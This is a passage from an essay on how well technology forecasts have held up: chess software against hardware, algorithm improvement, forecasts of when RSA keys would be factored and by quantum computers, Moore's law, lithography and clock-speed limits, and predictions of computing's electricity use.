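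The two studies disagree about chess largely because compute and software improved together, which makes R² a poor measure of how much each contributed. If compute rises tenfold every five years, each tenfold increase adds 100 Elo points, and better methods add another 20 points a year, the rating rises by 200 points every five years. A graph of rating against the logarithm of compute is then a straight line with a slope of 200 points per tenfold increase. Compute "explains" 100% of the variation even though it produced only half of the gain.

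Thompson and his co-authors partly concede this by crediting compute together with the algorithm changes needed to use it. They argue that the link is causal because engineers run tests before buying a bigger machine. Weather forecasters, for example, let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the result improves. Such tests show that compute helps, but not what share of the historical gain it produced. The lower figure for Go fits this explanation, because Monte Carlo search let programs get much stronger without a matching jump in hardware.

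In 2008, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which ranks programs by playing them against each other, moved some of its tests to much faster computers just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The top rating jumped, but the association's list alone was not enough to tell whether the new program or the faster hardware was responsible. Grace compared it with two other lists. Their top ratings also jumped, and one of them had certainly kept its hardware unchanged, so the new program was clearly better. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by roughly 120 points more, about as much as the average older program gained from the faster machines.

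The two inputs may rise together because better hardware leads to better algorithms. Overcoming Bias suggests that programmers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need fast computers to try them out. Some better algorithms may also have so much overhead that they help only on large machines. In either case, better hardware would cause some of the progress that Grace credits to software, and software progress would slow if hardware stopped improving.

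None of this matters much for predicting ratings, because a line with a slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute works as long as software keeps improving at its usual pace. The line becomes unreliable when compute changes and software doesn't, or the reverse, and an export ban is meant to cause that kind of change. Estimates of efficiency gains in neural networks have the same problem.

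### Modern chess software on a 1994 PC

An experiment that holds the computer fixed avoids part of the problem. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, could examine. He ran 10,000 matches between the slowed versions, the full version and some older programs, and converted the limits into the speeds of real processors. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions a second. The 486-DX4, a desktop computer chip that went on sale in 1994, ran at about 70 million.

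A PC could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) reports that Stockfish, running at the speed of a good 1997 PC, played at a rating of about 3,000. That is 150 points above Kasparov, enough to score about 70% against him. Hippke estimates that modern software is worth two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

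He kept the computer's memory constant, which he says may be unrealistic for very old machines, and he thinks his compute estimates could be off by 20% or somewhat more. Neither problem seems large enough to remove a hundredfold gap. Results from actual games are consistent with such a gap. In 2009 a program running on a 528 MHz mobile phone won a tournament at grandmaster level, according to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*. Even an eight-core PC from about 2017 examined only roughly a tenth as many positions per second as Deep Blue had.

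It is less clear that programmers could have written Stockfish in 1994. Its developers chose many of its settings by playing huge numbers of test games on modern computers, and Hippke's figures leave out that compute. The advantage of modern software was also smaller at the speed of the 386, the 486's predecessor. Leela Chess Zero, a newer program built around a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow PC. Part of the gain from better chess methods therefore depends on how much compute is available.

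### Linear programming and other solvers

The most quoted case of algorithms improving faster than hardware comes from linear programming, the mathematics of choosing the best plan, such as how much of each product a factory should make, within fixed limits. The mathematician Martin Grötschel followed one production-planning problem from 1988 to 2003, during which it became 43 million times faster to solve. A calculation that took a minute in 2003 would have taken about 82 years in 1988. Faster processors contributed a factor of 1,000, or 1.6x a year, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000, or 2x a year.

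Grace thinks this example was very likely chosen for its large speed-up. Robert Bixby, who helped to write two of the leading commercial solvers, gave a more balanced comparison for another type of linear program. By 2004, algorithms had made it 3,300 times faster to solve, and machines 1,600 times. The algorithms hardly improved from 2004 to 2011, so anyone who extended the earlier trend would have greatly overestimated their progress.

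Progress lasted longer on a harder version of the problem, in which some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as how many warehouses to build. Bixby ran successive versions of the solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,852 practical problems, apparently all on the same hardware. The solver's speed roughly doubled every year.

Measured progress in solvers also depends on who picks the problems. Boolean satisfiability solvers, which engineers use to check chip designs, look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. Grace found that their speed rose by 5% to 15% a year in competitions, but it rose far more on examples one researcher collected afterwards. One of those examples took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, although a faster computer may explain part of the gain. Another was not solved within the 3,000-second limit in 1994, 1996, 1998 or 2001.

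### 113 families of algorithms

In 2010 a panel of scientific advisers to the US president used linear programming to argue that better algorithms often improved performance more than faster processors did. Sherry and Thompson, in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to find out whether linear programming was typical. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list.

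They counted an improvement only when a new algorithm made the number of steps grow more slowly as the problem got larger. To sort a list of *n* items, a simple method takes about *n*² steps and a better one about *n* × log *n*. This standard excludes small gains, as well as chess and Go programs, which don't guarantee the best answer.

The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Nearly half barely improved, but the top 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. These were mostly problems whose first algorithm took a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the problem. One is arranging a search tree so that the most common lookups are the fastest. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method that takes about *n*³ steps, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker found one that takes about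 *n* × log *n*. Fifty years later that was still the best known growth rate for an exact answer.

Hardware speeds rose smoothly over the same decades, while algorithms improved abruptly, which an average over all the families would hide. A forecaster who extended the trend for search trees would have predicted no progress before 1971 and far too much a year later.

Grace found smooth progress in chess, but the two results are compatible. A chess program combines many small improvements to its search and its scoring of positions, which together produce fairly steady progress. An exact algorithm usually improves through a single new idea. This is close to the distinction Armstrong and his co-authors drew between grind and insight, and it suggests that trends are a better guide for large systems with many parts than for single mathematical problems.

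The comparison with hardware depends on the size of the problem. Replacing *n*² steps with *n* × log *n* saves a factor of about 100 when *n* is a thousand and about 50,000 when *n* is a million, while a faster computer gives the same speedup at any size. The share of families that improved faster than hardware was 18% for problems with a thousand items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at those three sizes, and it overtook hardware only at about a trillion items.

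### Matrix multiplication

These figures ignore the constant factor in front of the growth rate. A method that needs 1,000 × *n* steps is slower than one that needs *n*² steps until *n* passes 1,000. Sherry and Thompson checked the constants for 65% of their families and found no general tendency for them to grow, but they point to matrix multiplication as an important exception.

Most of the computing in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and decades of work lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. To Sherry and Thompson's knowledge, nobody had implemented the record-setting method of 1990 or its successors, because their constant factors were so large, so these methods had not sped up matrix multiplication in practice.

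OpenAI has since published a faster method, in October 2026, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For matrices with 10,000 rows, *n*^2.25 is a thousand times smaller than the schoolbook method's *n*³, so a constant a thousand times larger would cancel the whole gain. The size of the constant does not follow from the exponent. Even if the new method had the same constant as the earlier record-holders, moving from 2.37 to 2.25 would reduce the work at that size by only a factor of three. The proof also shows that no future method can lower the exponent further, so any later gains will have to come from the constant.

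## Forecasts of when RSA codes would be broken, 1976 to 2026

Anyone who encrypts a secret needs to know how long the code will stay secure, so cryptographers have published forecasts of the cost of breaking codes for fifty years. Many of these concern RSA, an encryption method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977. The RSA forecasts are easy to score because a public record shows the largest number that people had factored by each date.

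### Why RSA depends on factoring

An RSA user picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it in practice requires the two primes. A computer can multiply two 60-digit primes almost instantly, but recovering the primes from their product, which is called factoring, is much harder. The obvious method, trying every prime up to the square root of the product, takes about 10^62 divisions for a 129-digit product.

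The length of an RSA key is the length of the product, which cryptographers give in bits (binary digits) or decimal digits. One decimal digit equals about 3.3 bits. In 1991 the inventors' company published a list of products and offered cash prizes for factoring them. Their names are confusing, as Cook points out in *New RSA number factored*, because some use the length in bits and others the length in decimal digits. RSA-768 has 768 bits, but RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits, and is the larger number.

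### Guy's doubt and Rivest's 40 quadrillion years

In 1976 the mathematician Richard Guy wrote that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored ordinary 80-digit numbers before the end of the century. The records that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier lists (Schneier (1995), in *Factoring*) reached 80 digits in 1985 and 100 digits in 1989. If factoring 80-digit numbers was routine by the time the record reached 100 digits, it became routine at least 11 years earlier than Guy expected.

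In 1977, Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit product of two 63-digit primes would take at least 40 quadrillion years. He assumed the best factoring method then known and a computer that took one nanosecond to multiply two 125-digit numbers and find the remainder after dividing by a third. That August, the inventors of RSA published a message in Scientific American encrypted with a 129-digit product of two primes, and offered $100 to the first person to decrypt it.

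A team of volunteers decoded the message in April 1994. Atkins, Graff and colleagues try to reconstruct Rivest's estimate in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, which is named after the message. His machine would carry out 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications in 40 quadrillion years. The fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 needed at most 1.3 × 10^32, so they suspect that he used that method and miscounted the zeros, though Rivest could not remember.

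The forecast erred on the factoring method rather than the machine, since one nanosecond per multiplication was still barely imaginable in 1994. On the same machine, a newer technique called the elliptic curve method would probably have broken the 129-digit challenge in about two months. Atkins and colleagues estimated that better methods alone had made the attack 240 quadrillion times faster.

Rivest based his estimate on the "best factoring algorithm known", so it did not allow for better methods, and it went out of date almost immediately. In their 1978 paper on RSA, the inventors gave a formula for the number of steps needed by a newer method, the linear sieve. For a 125-digit number it gives about 3 × 10^17 steps, or eleven years on Rivest's imaginary machine. The formula is rough and leaves out part of the work, but it shows that the figure of 40 quadrillion years was a poor guide to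 the difficulty of factoring in general.

The 1994 computation took 4,000 to 6,000 MIPS-years. A MIPS-year is about 3 × 10^13 instructions, the number a computer executes in a year at one million per second. About 600 people contributed time on more than 1,600 machines over seven months. MIPS-years are a poor measure of factoring work because factoring programs spend most of their time fetching data from memory. The team estimated that the same job would have taken 1,700 MIPS-years on one model of workstation and nearly 6,000 on another.

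### How sieves changed the growth of the cost

The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, which looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the product, *N*.

One way to factor *N* = 1,649 is to find two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by *N*. Dividing 41² by *N* leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². Multiplying 41 by 43 gives 1,763, which leaves 114 when divided by *N*. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, and *N* must divide 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. Since 34 is 2 × 17 and 194 is 2 × 97, the prime factors of *N* are 17 and 97. Some pairs of squares give only the trivial factorization 1 × *N*, and the search then continues with another pair.

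Factoring a large number has two main stages. In the sieving stage, many computers search separately for squares whose remainders break up into small primes, as 32 and 200 do. In the matrix stage, a single powerful machine finds a set of remainders whose product is a square. The number field sieve, which John Pollard invented in 1988, follows the same plan but needs to break up smaller numbers. These are more likely to consist only of small primes, so the search takes less time.

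The methods differ most in how quickly the number of steps grows as the number to be factored gets longer. For a number of *n* bits, trial division, which tries every divisor, takes about 2^(n/2) steps, while the quadratic sieve takes something like 2^√n, according to Lawrence in *quadratic sieve*. With the number field sieve, the exponent grows roughly with the cube root of *n*. Going from 129 digits to 155 multiplies the steps by ten trillion for trial division, but only by about 90 for the quadratic sieve.

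A common key length in the 1990s was 512 bits, or 155 digits. Atkins and colleagues expected the quadratic sieve to need 500,000 to a million MIPS-years to factor a number of that size, but they declined to make a firm prediction because the number field sieve might do better. According to Schneier, mathematicians in 1989 would have said that the number field sieve would never be practical. He estimated that it would need 30,000 MIPS-years, and in August 1999 a team used it to factor RSA-155 in under 10,000.

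Faster hardware has since made the older method practical at these sizes too. The first factorisation of a 100-digit number, in the late 1980s, took about 30 MIPS-years. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program that runs the quadratic sieve on graphics chips, factors a number that size in 51 seconds on one Nvidia H100. It has also factored RSA-155.

### Two early tables of key lengths

Schneier observed in 1995 that the length of the numbers people could factor doubled every decade, and he extended the trend. His long-range table starts at 1,024 bits in 1995 and reaches 2,048 in 2005 and 8,192 in 2025. The record went from about 430 bits in 1994 to 896 in 2026, so one doubling took 32 years. His trend came from an unusual period, when researchers were increasing their effort at a rate nobody could sustain. Between 1983 and 1994 the work behind a record rose from 0.1 to 5,000 MIPS-years,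 as they went from a few hours on one Cray to months on 1,600 computers.

A table Rivest published in 1990 erred in the other direction, underestimating progress in factoring. He estimated that an attacker with $25 million, using the number field sieve and technology that improved by 33% a year, could factor a 631-bit number in 2010 and a 677-bit number in 2020. A team factored a 768-bit number in December 2009. Schneier had correctly called the table "much too optimistic" about the safety of short keys.

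### Lenstra and Verheul's formula

Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001) combined hardware, budgets and methods in a single model. Arjen Lenstra had helped break the 129-digit challenge.

They started from DES, a 56-bit American encryption standard of 1977, and assumed that businesses could safely rely on it until 1982. Breaking it took about 500,000 MIPS-years, so they treated that amount of work as out of reach for a commercial attacker in 1982. They then let the amount grow:

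out-of-reach work in year *y* = 500,000 × 2^((y − 1982) / 1.5) × 2^((y − 1982) / 10) MIPS-years

The first power of two reflects their assumption that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. The second reflects attackers' budgets, which they expected to double every ten years, as the American economy had done before adjusting for inflation. For 2020 the formula gives 2.9 × 10^14 MIPS-years.

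To turn this into a key length, they began with the 10,000 MIPS-years that factoring the 512-bit number took in 1999. They used the theoretical running time of the number field sieve to estimate the extra work for a longer key, and assumed that better methods would halve the work every 18 months after 1999. A key is long enough for a given year if breaking it would still take at least the amount of work considered out of reach that year. Together, the three trends increase an attacker's effective compute by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

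The 18-month figure for methods was based on the previous 25 years, when better algorithms had contributed about as much as faster machines. Lenstra and Verheul checked it by starting from the 100-digit factorisation of 1988 or the 129-digit one of 1994 instead, and the key sizes hardly changed.

They offered their key sizes as cautious lower bounds and said they did not aim to predict the future. When in doubt, they usually chose assumptions that made attacks easier, and they thought unpublished attacks were probably many years ahead of published ones. They also warned that a single new idea could invalidate any such extrapolation. In the 1980s, a new type of attack had suddenly broken a then popular family of codes based on the knapsack problem.

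The table compares their minimum key lengths with the numbers people later factored. Before 2000, their list includes only even years, so some entries in the fifth column are based on interpolation.

| Number | Length in bits | Factored | Minimum length for that year | Last year for which its length was enough | Years it lasted beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | 1,323 | 1994 | 15 |
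| RSA-240 | 795 | November 2019 | 1,825 | 1995 | 24 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 1,881 | 1996 | 24 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 2,236 | 1997 | 29 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 2,236 | 1998 | 28 |

The bound held every time. By the same model, the 2,048-bit keys in general use today became too short after 2022, but nobody has publicly factored even a 1,024-bit key.

Some of this margin was deliberate, but some came from a mistaken forecast about factoring methods. The factoring of RSA-240 gives a rough check. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) report in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm* that it took about 1,000 core-years (years of work by one processor core) at 2.1 GHz. Lenstra and Verheul had counted a year's work by a 1999 PC as one MIPS-year per megahertz, which makes the total about 2 million MIPS-years. Lenstra and Verheul's formula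 for the work needed with 1999 methods gives about 140 million.

So better methods had reduced the work by a factor of about 65 in twenty years, when the model allowed for a factor of 10,000. The work had halved every 40 months instead of every 18. The real gain was probably smaller still, because a modern core does more in each clock cycle than a 1999 PC did, and the formula overstates the work needed to factor numbers much longer than 512 bits.

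Boudot and colleagues solved a related problem, the discrete logarithm, at 795 bits. They found that on identical hardware it would have taken 25% less time than the 768-bit record of 2016, though it was expected to be 2.25 times harder. Careful tuning and tricks that specialists already knew had produced a threefold gain in three and a half years. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team, concluded in *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography* (2024) that "progress is not about Moore's law".

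### How RSA-260 fell

The same group factored RSA-250 in February 2020. The computation took 2,700 core-years according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*, or about 2,900 according to a later figure from Thomé. The record then stood for six and a half years. In March 2024 Thomé said there might not be many more records. He thought academics who borrowed spare computers could not go much further, and he described each record as "a formidable amount of work for just one paper or two".

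Three more numbers were factored in 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, found the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September. According to a summary of his technical account by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz (*Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*), he used the number field sieve and an optimised version of CADO-NFS, the open-source program that Thomé's group had written. He moved the most demanding parts of the computation to graphics chips with help from Cognition's Devin AI coding agents.

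The calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at roughly $414,000, and finished about two weeks after the main run started. Thomé expected RSA-260 to take around three times as much computation as RSA-250, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* That would be 8,000 to 9,000 core-years, which implies that each graphics chip did the work of something like 600 processor cores. Lu estimated that he had made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known practice.

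Lenstra and Verheul also judged one bottleneck correctly. In 2001 specialists saw the matrix stage as the main obstacle to larger factorisations, because many machines could not easily share the work. Lenstra and Verheul thought this obstacle was unlikely to last, so they refused to recommend shorter keys because of it, though some people were tempted to. The RSA-260 matrix had 656 million rows, over a thousand times as many as the 1994 matrix, yet the matrix stage took less than a tenth of the GPU time.

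Sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored, an Anthropic researcher factored RSA-896 with Claude and idle graphics chips (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). RSA-270, which has 895 bits, was factored the same year. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks the record, attributes all three factorizations to faster engineering, not new mathematics. Thomé was right that the obstacle was the labour involved, but he did not foresee that companies with spare chips would take on the work or that AI agents would do part of it.

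### How far away RSA-2048 is

*Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to break than RSA-896. Cook, using a different formula, estimates that it is roughly 10^10 times harder to break than RSA-260.

The threshold formula converts the larger figure into a date that depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. At Lenstra and Verheul's 2.7x a year, attackers would close the gap in about 24 years. The difficulty of the record numbers has grown much more slowly. By the cost formula, RSA-896 is about 40 times harder than RSA-768, an increase of 25% a year, and at that rate the gap would take about 110 years to close. The lower rate partly reflects how few people tried for records, so it is weak evidence of what a government could do.

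Thomé rejects such extrapolations. The formula for the amount of computation required contains an error term that shrinks to zero only for unimaginably large numbers, and in practice people leave it out. He thinks existing software can support estimates up to 1,024 bits, but "beyond that, all bets are off".

Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring, which nobody has proved. An attacker may find an easier way to break it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways both to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures and to factor the keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure. Two months earlier, *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) had reported an attack on RSA without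 the random padding that most systems add. The attack was not yet very practical, but a state could carry it out.

### Quantum computers

Lenstra and Verheul left quantum computers out of their model because nobody knew whether anyone could build a large one. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and a method that Peter Shor published in 1994 would let a big enough machine factor large numbers quickly. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a useful machine needs many of them for error correction. The number required must itself be forecast, and the forecasts have been falling.

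In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million noisy qubits could break a 2,048-bit key in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the number to under a million, but with a running time of up to a week. A 2026 estimate is 100,000 (Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*). The estimates fell 200-fold in seven years, halving about every 11 months. The whole reduction came from better designs on paper, so a forecaster who counted only the qubits in laboratories would have missed it. The designs assume different hardware and running times, so the three numbers are not strictly comparable.

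Existing quantum computers are far from breaking RSA. The largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored with Shor's method on real hardware is 21, and Cook says that quantum computers can't factor even that without cheating. In 2024 Thomé expected it to be at least a few decades before a quantum computer was the first to factor a significant challenge number. American standards-setters are more cautious. They plan to deprecate RSA from 2030 and disallow it after 2035, though these dates are bounds, like Lenstra and Verheul's.

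### The joint statement of December 2026

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports weaknesses that the companies say pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Rumours that AI had broken RSA were already circulating. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found in late November that no lab had published a factoring method or shown a break of a real key. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had heard about one expected result but not seen the work, wrote that it would not put any system now in use in imminent danger. A panel of 21 cryptographers formed to assess such findings has published a first assessment of Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography, the mathematics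 behind several of the systems due to replace RSA.

Cryptographers have long favoured waiting, often 90 days, before publishing attacks so that people can repair their systems first. Until these findings appear in full, forecasters outside the labs cannot tell how much easier an attack has become.

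## Predicted limits from chips, electricity, data and money, 1965 to 2026

Lenstra and Verheul assumed hardware would keep improving at a steady pace, which let them build a formula for key lengths. Other forecasters have expected that growth to slow or stop for lack of something, such as precise enough tools, cooling, electricity, training data or money.

### Moore's projections of 1965 and 1975

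Gordon Moore ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published the first version of what became Moore's law in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but also makes the chip more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it. So at any date, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. It had been doubling every year, and he saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components by 1975.

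He had only five data points, but Mollick (2006), who traced the law's history at MIT, judges the forecast quite accurate.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, traced the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 to three sources. The largest chips had about 20 times the area, finer lines fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area, and cleverer designs that wasted less space accounted for the remaining factor of about 100. Moore thought designers could gain at most another factor of four by saving space, because a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already packed its components almost as tightly as possible. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by 1980.

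Moore's new rate was right, but the slowdown came almost at once. Charge-coupled memories failed because natural background radiation corrupted them, so the industry never got the last burst of growth that Moore had counted on. If the doubling time went straight to two years in 1975, chips in 1980 held less than a fifth of the components that annual doubling would have given them, and would need another five years at the slower pace to reach that number. That gap is an upper limit on Moore's error, because he expected growth to slow gradually.

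Mollick cautions that people kept changing what Moore's law measured. In 1965 it described the chip with the lowest cost per component, in 1975 the most complex chips on sale, and by the early 1980s the density of memory chips. Companies also used it to set production targets, which made it partly a plan. That weakens the law as evidence of anyone's foresight, but an outsider can still reasonably extrapolate a plan that a whole industry follows.

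### How the errors of trend forecasts grow

The 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested ranged from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer. For each forecast they extended the trend of the previous six years by up to 20 years, and they made 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as their model predicted:

expected squared error is proportional to *τ* + *τ*² / *m*

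Here *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to fit the trend. The first term comes from random shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, and it is the larger term when *τ* exceeds *m*. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts, because years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another.

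The table shows the results of their full formula, which allows for such runs of good and bad years, for two of the technologies, assuming 16 years of past data. The "typical error" is the factor by which the forecast cost is typically too high or too low. The last column converts that error into years of progress at the technology's usual rate.

| Technology | Years ahead | Typical error in cost | The same error in years |
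|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (cost falls about 40% a year) | 5 | 2.4x | 1.7 |
| | 10 | 4x | 2.8 |
| | 20 | 10x | 4.7 |
| Solar panels (cost falls about 10% a year) | 5 | 1.7x | 5.4 |
| | 10 | 2.4x | 8.7 |
| | 20 | 4.3x | 14.6 |

Transistor forecasts are off by a larger factor but fewer years, because transistor costs change so quickly. A forecaster in the 1970s or 1980s who extended the transistor trend by a decade could expect to be right to within about three years, much better than most outcome forecasts for bombs, chess or codes.

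The test makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of the nuclear age would not have known to leave it out, and expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. At horizons beyond about 11 years, actual progress was also slightly slower than the trend.

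*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares cost forecasts based on time trends with forecasts based on Wright's law, which ties a technology's cost to the total number of units produced. The Wright's law forecasts were only slightly more accurate, and when one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one.

### The end of optical lithography

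Chip makers print circuits by optical lithography, shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Light cannot print details much finer than its wavelength, so many engineers expected the process to reach its limit soon and another kind of beam to replace it.

Moore avoided this mistake in 1965, when he calculated that existing optical techniques could fit 65,000 components on a chip without the electron beams that researchers were studying. By 1975 he was looking ahead to lines thinner than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre), and he pointed to electron beams and X-rays as the way to print them. Factories later printed lines that thin using light instead.

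The reason is in the formula for the finest line that a machine can print:

finest line = *k* × wavelength / aperture

The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and *k* depends on the mask, the coating and the skill of the process engineers. A machine of the late 1970s used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres, an aperture of 0.28 and a *k* of about 0.8, so it printed lines about 1.25 micrometres wide. Forecasters who allowed for only small improvements in those numbers put the limit near one micrometre. When factories passed it, forecasters lowered the predicted limit to half a micrometre, and then further.

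Engineers improved all three numbers by shortening the wavelength to 193 nanometres, putting water between the lens and the silicon to raise the aperture to 1.35, and pushing *k* close to its theoretical minimum of 0.25. With these changes, a machine can print lines under 40 nanometres wide in a single exposure and finer ones in several. Since 2019 the most advanced factories have used extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The predictions were roughly right about the machines of their day but, like Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years, were based on the assumption that the method would stay the same.

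### Clock speeds and the heat limit

Industry forecasters made the opposite mistake about clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. They didn't foresee a limit that would soon stop clock speeds from rising.

In 1999 the Semiconductor Industry Association expected the leading chip to speed up from 400 to 1,800 megahertz in a decade or so, according to an article reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999). Intel was selling a 2,000-megahertz processor by 2001, so the forecast was about eight years too slow. The industry's 2001 roadmap was too optimistic, projecting more than 10,000 megahertz for 2010. Intel reached 3,800 in 2004, cancelled a planned 4,000-megahertz version, and was still selling mainstream processors below 4,000 in 2010. No mainstream processor has reached 10,000 megahertz yet.

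The limit was heat. Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller components could run faster without producing more heat per unit of area, and in the 1970s Robert Dennard of IBM worked out the rule in detail. A transistor uses power each time it switches:

power per transistor is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance is the amount of charge that a transistor must move for each volt. If engineers make a transistor 30% shorter and 30% narrower, its area halves and its capacitance falls to 0.7 of the old value. If they also cut the voltage to 0.7 of its old value and raise the clock speed by a factor of 1.4, the power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. The chip then runs 40% faster while producing the same heat per square millimetre, because power and area have both halved.

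This worked until engineers could no longer lower the voltage, because transistors with a very low voltage leak current even when switched off. With the voltage fixed, the same step halves each transistor's area but leaves its power unchanged, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* dates the breakdown of Dennard's rule to the mid-2000s.

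Designers responded to the heat limit by keeping clock speeds roughly constant and using the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Forecasts of transistor counts therefore held up, while forecasts of clock speed failed badly. Programs that could split their work among many processors kept getting faster, and neural networks are an extreme example. The limit had much less effect on the growth of compute than on which programs benefited from new chips.

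Heat remained a problem, however. Heat per square millimetre still rises by about 40% per generation at a constant clock speed if the voltage does not fall. The International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and projects another fourfold rise by 2027.

### Half of the American grid

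In May 1999 Peter Huber, a Forbes columnist, and Mark Mills, a consultant, wrote in Forbes that computing and the internet would use half of the American electricity supply within the next decade. They estimated that the internet already used 8% of it, and all computers and chips together 13%. Mills had prepared the underlying report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal suppliers' association.

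Their calculation began with a personal computer and its accessories, which they said drew about 1,000 watts. The average user was online 12 hours a week, from which they derived about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Twelve hours a week at 1,000 watts comes to only about 620 kilowatt-hours a year, though they thought business users were online for longer. They then multiplied by at least 100 million devices, using different figures for different types, to reach 290 billion kilowatt-hours.

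Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who had measured office equipment for years, objected that a computer and monitor drew only about 150 watts. They also thought Huber and Mills had counted twice as many business computers as existed. In the published emails, the energy analyst Amory Lovins argued that efficiency was improving quickly enough to offset much of the growth. Mills replied that his total was in the right range because a government survey had found that computers in commercial buildings used the equivalent of 4% of national electricity as early as 1995.

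After Mills repeated the figures to Congress, Jonathan Koomey of the Berkeley laboratory checked them in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000) and found overestimates of four- to 25-fold. His group estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment accounted for about 3% of American electricity use, including the electricity needed to make it. Mills had also suggested that computers might account for some of a large official category called "other" commercial electricity use, but Koomey showed that nearly two-thirds of it was an accounting correction unrelated to computers.

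One piece of Koomey's evidence did not depend on counting machines. American electricity sales grew 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and then 2.1% a year, although internet use was growing rapidly and the economy was growing faster than before. If computing had used as much extra power as Mills claimed, growth in electricity sales should have sped up.

The starting error alone was enough to ruin the forecast. Computing's share had to grow almost fourfold to go from 13% to 50% in ten years, and the same growth from Koomey's 3% would have led to about 12%. Even that was far too high, if data centres are a guide. NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials, quotes an estimate that data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2010. This leaves out desktop computers, but they could not have made up the difference. Koomey was still answering Mills's claims years later in *Wild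 claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*.

### Flat demand, then fast growth

Quartz's *How much energy do data centers really use?* describes a 2017 estimate that data centres could use more than one-fifth of the world's energy by 2030.

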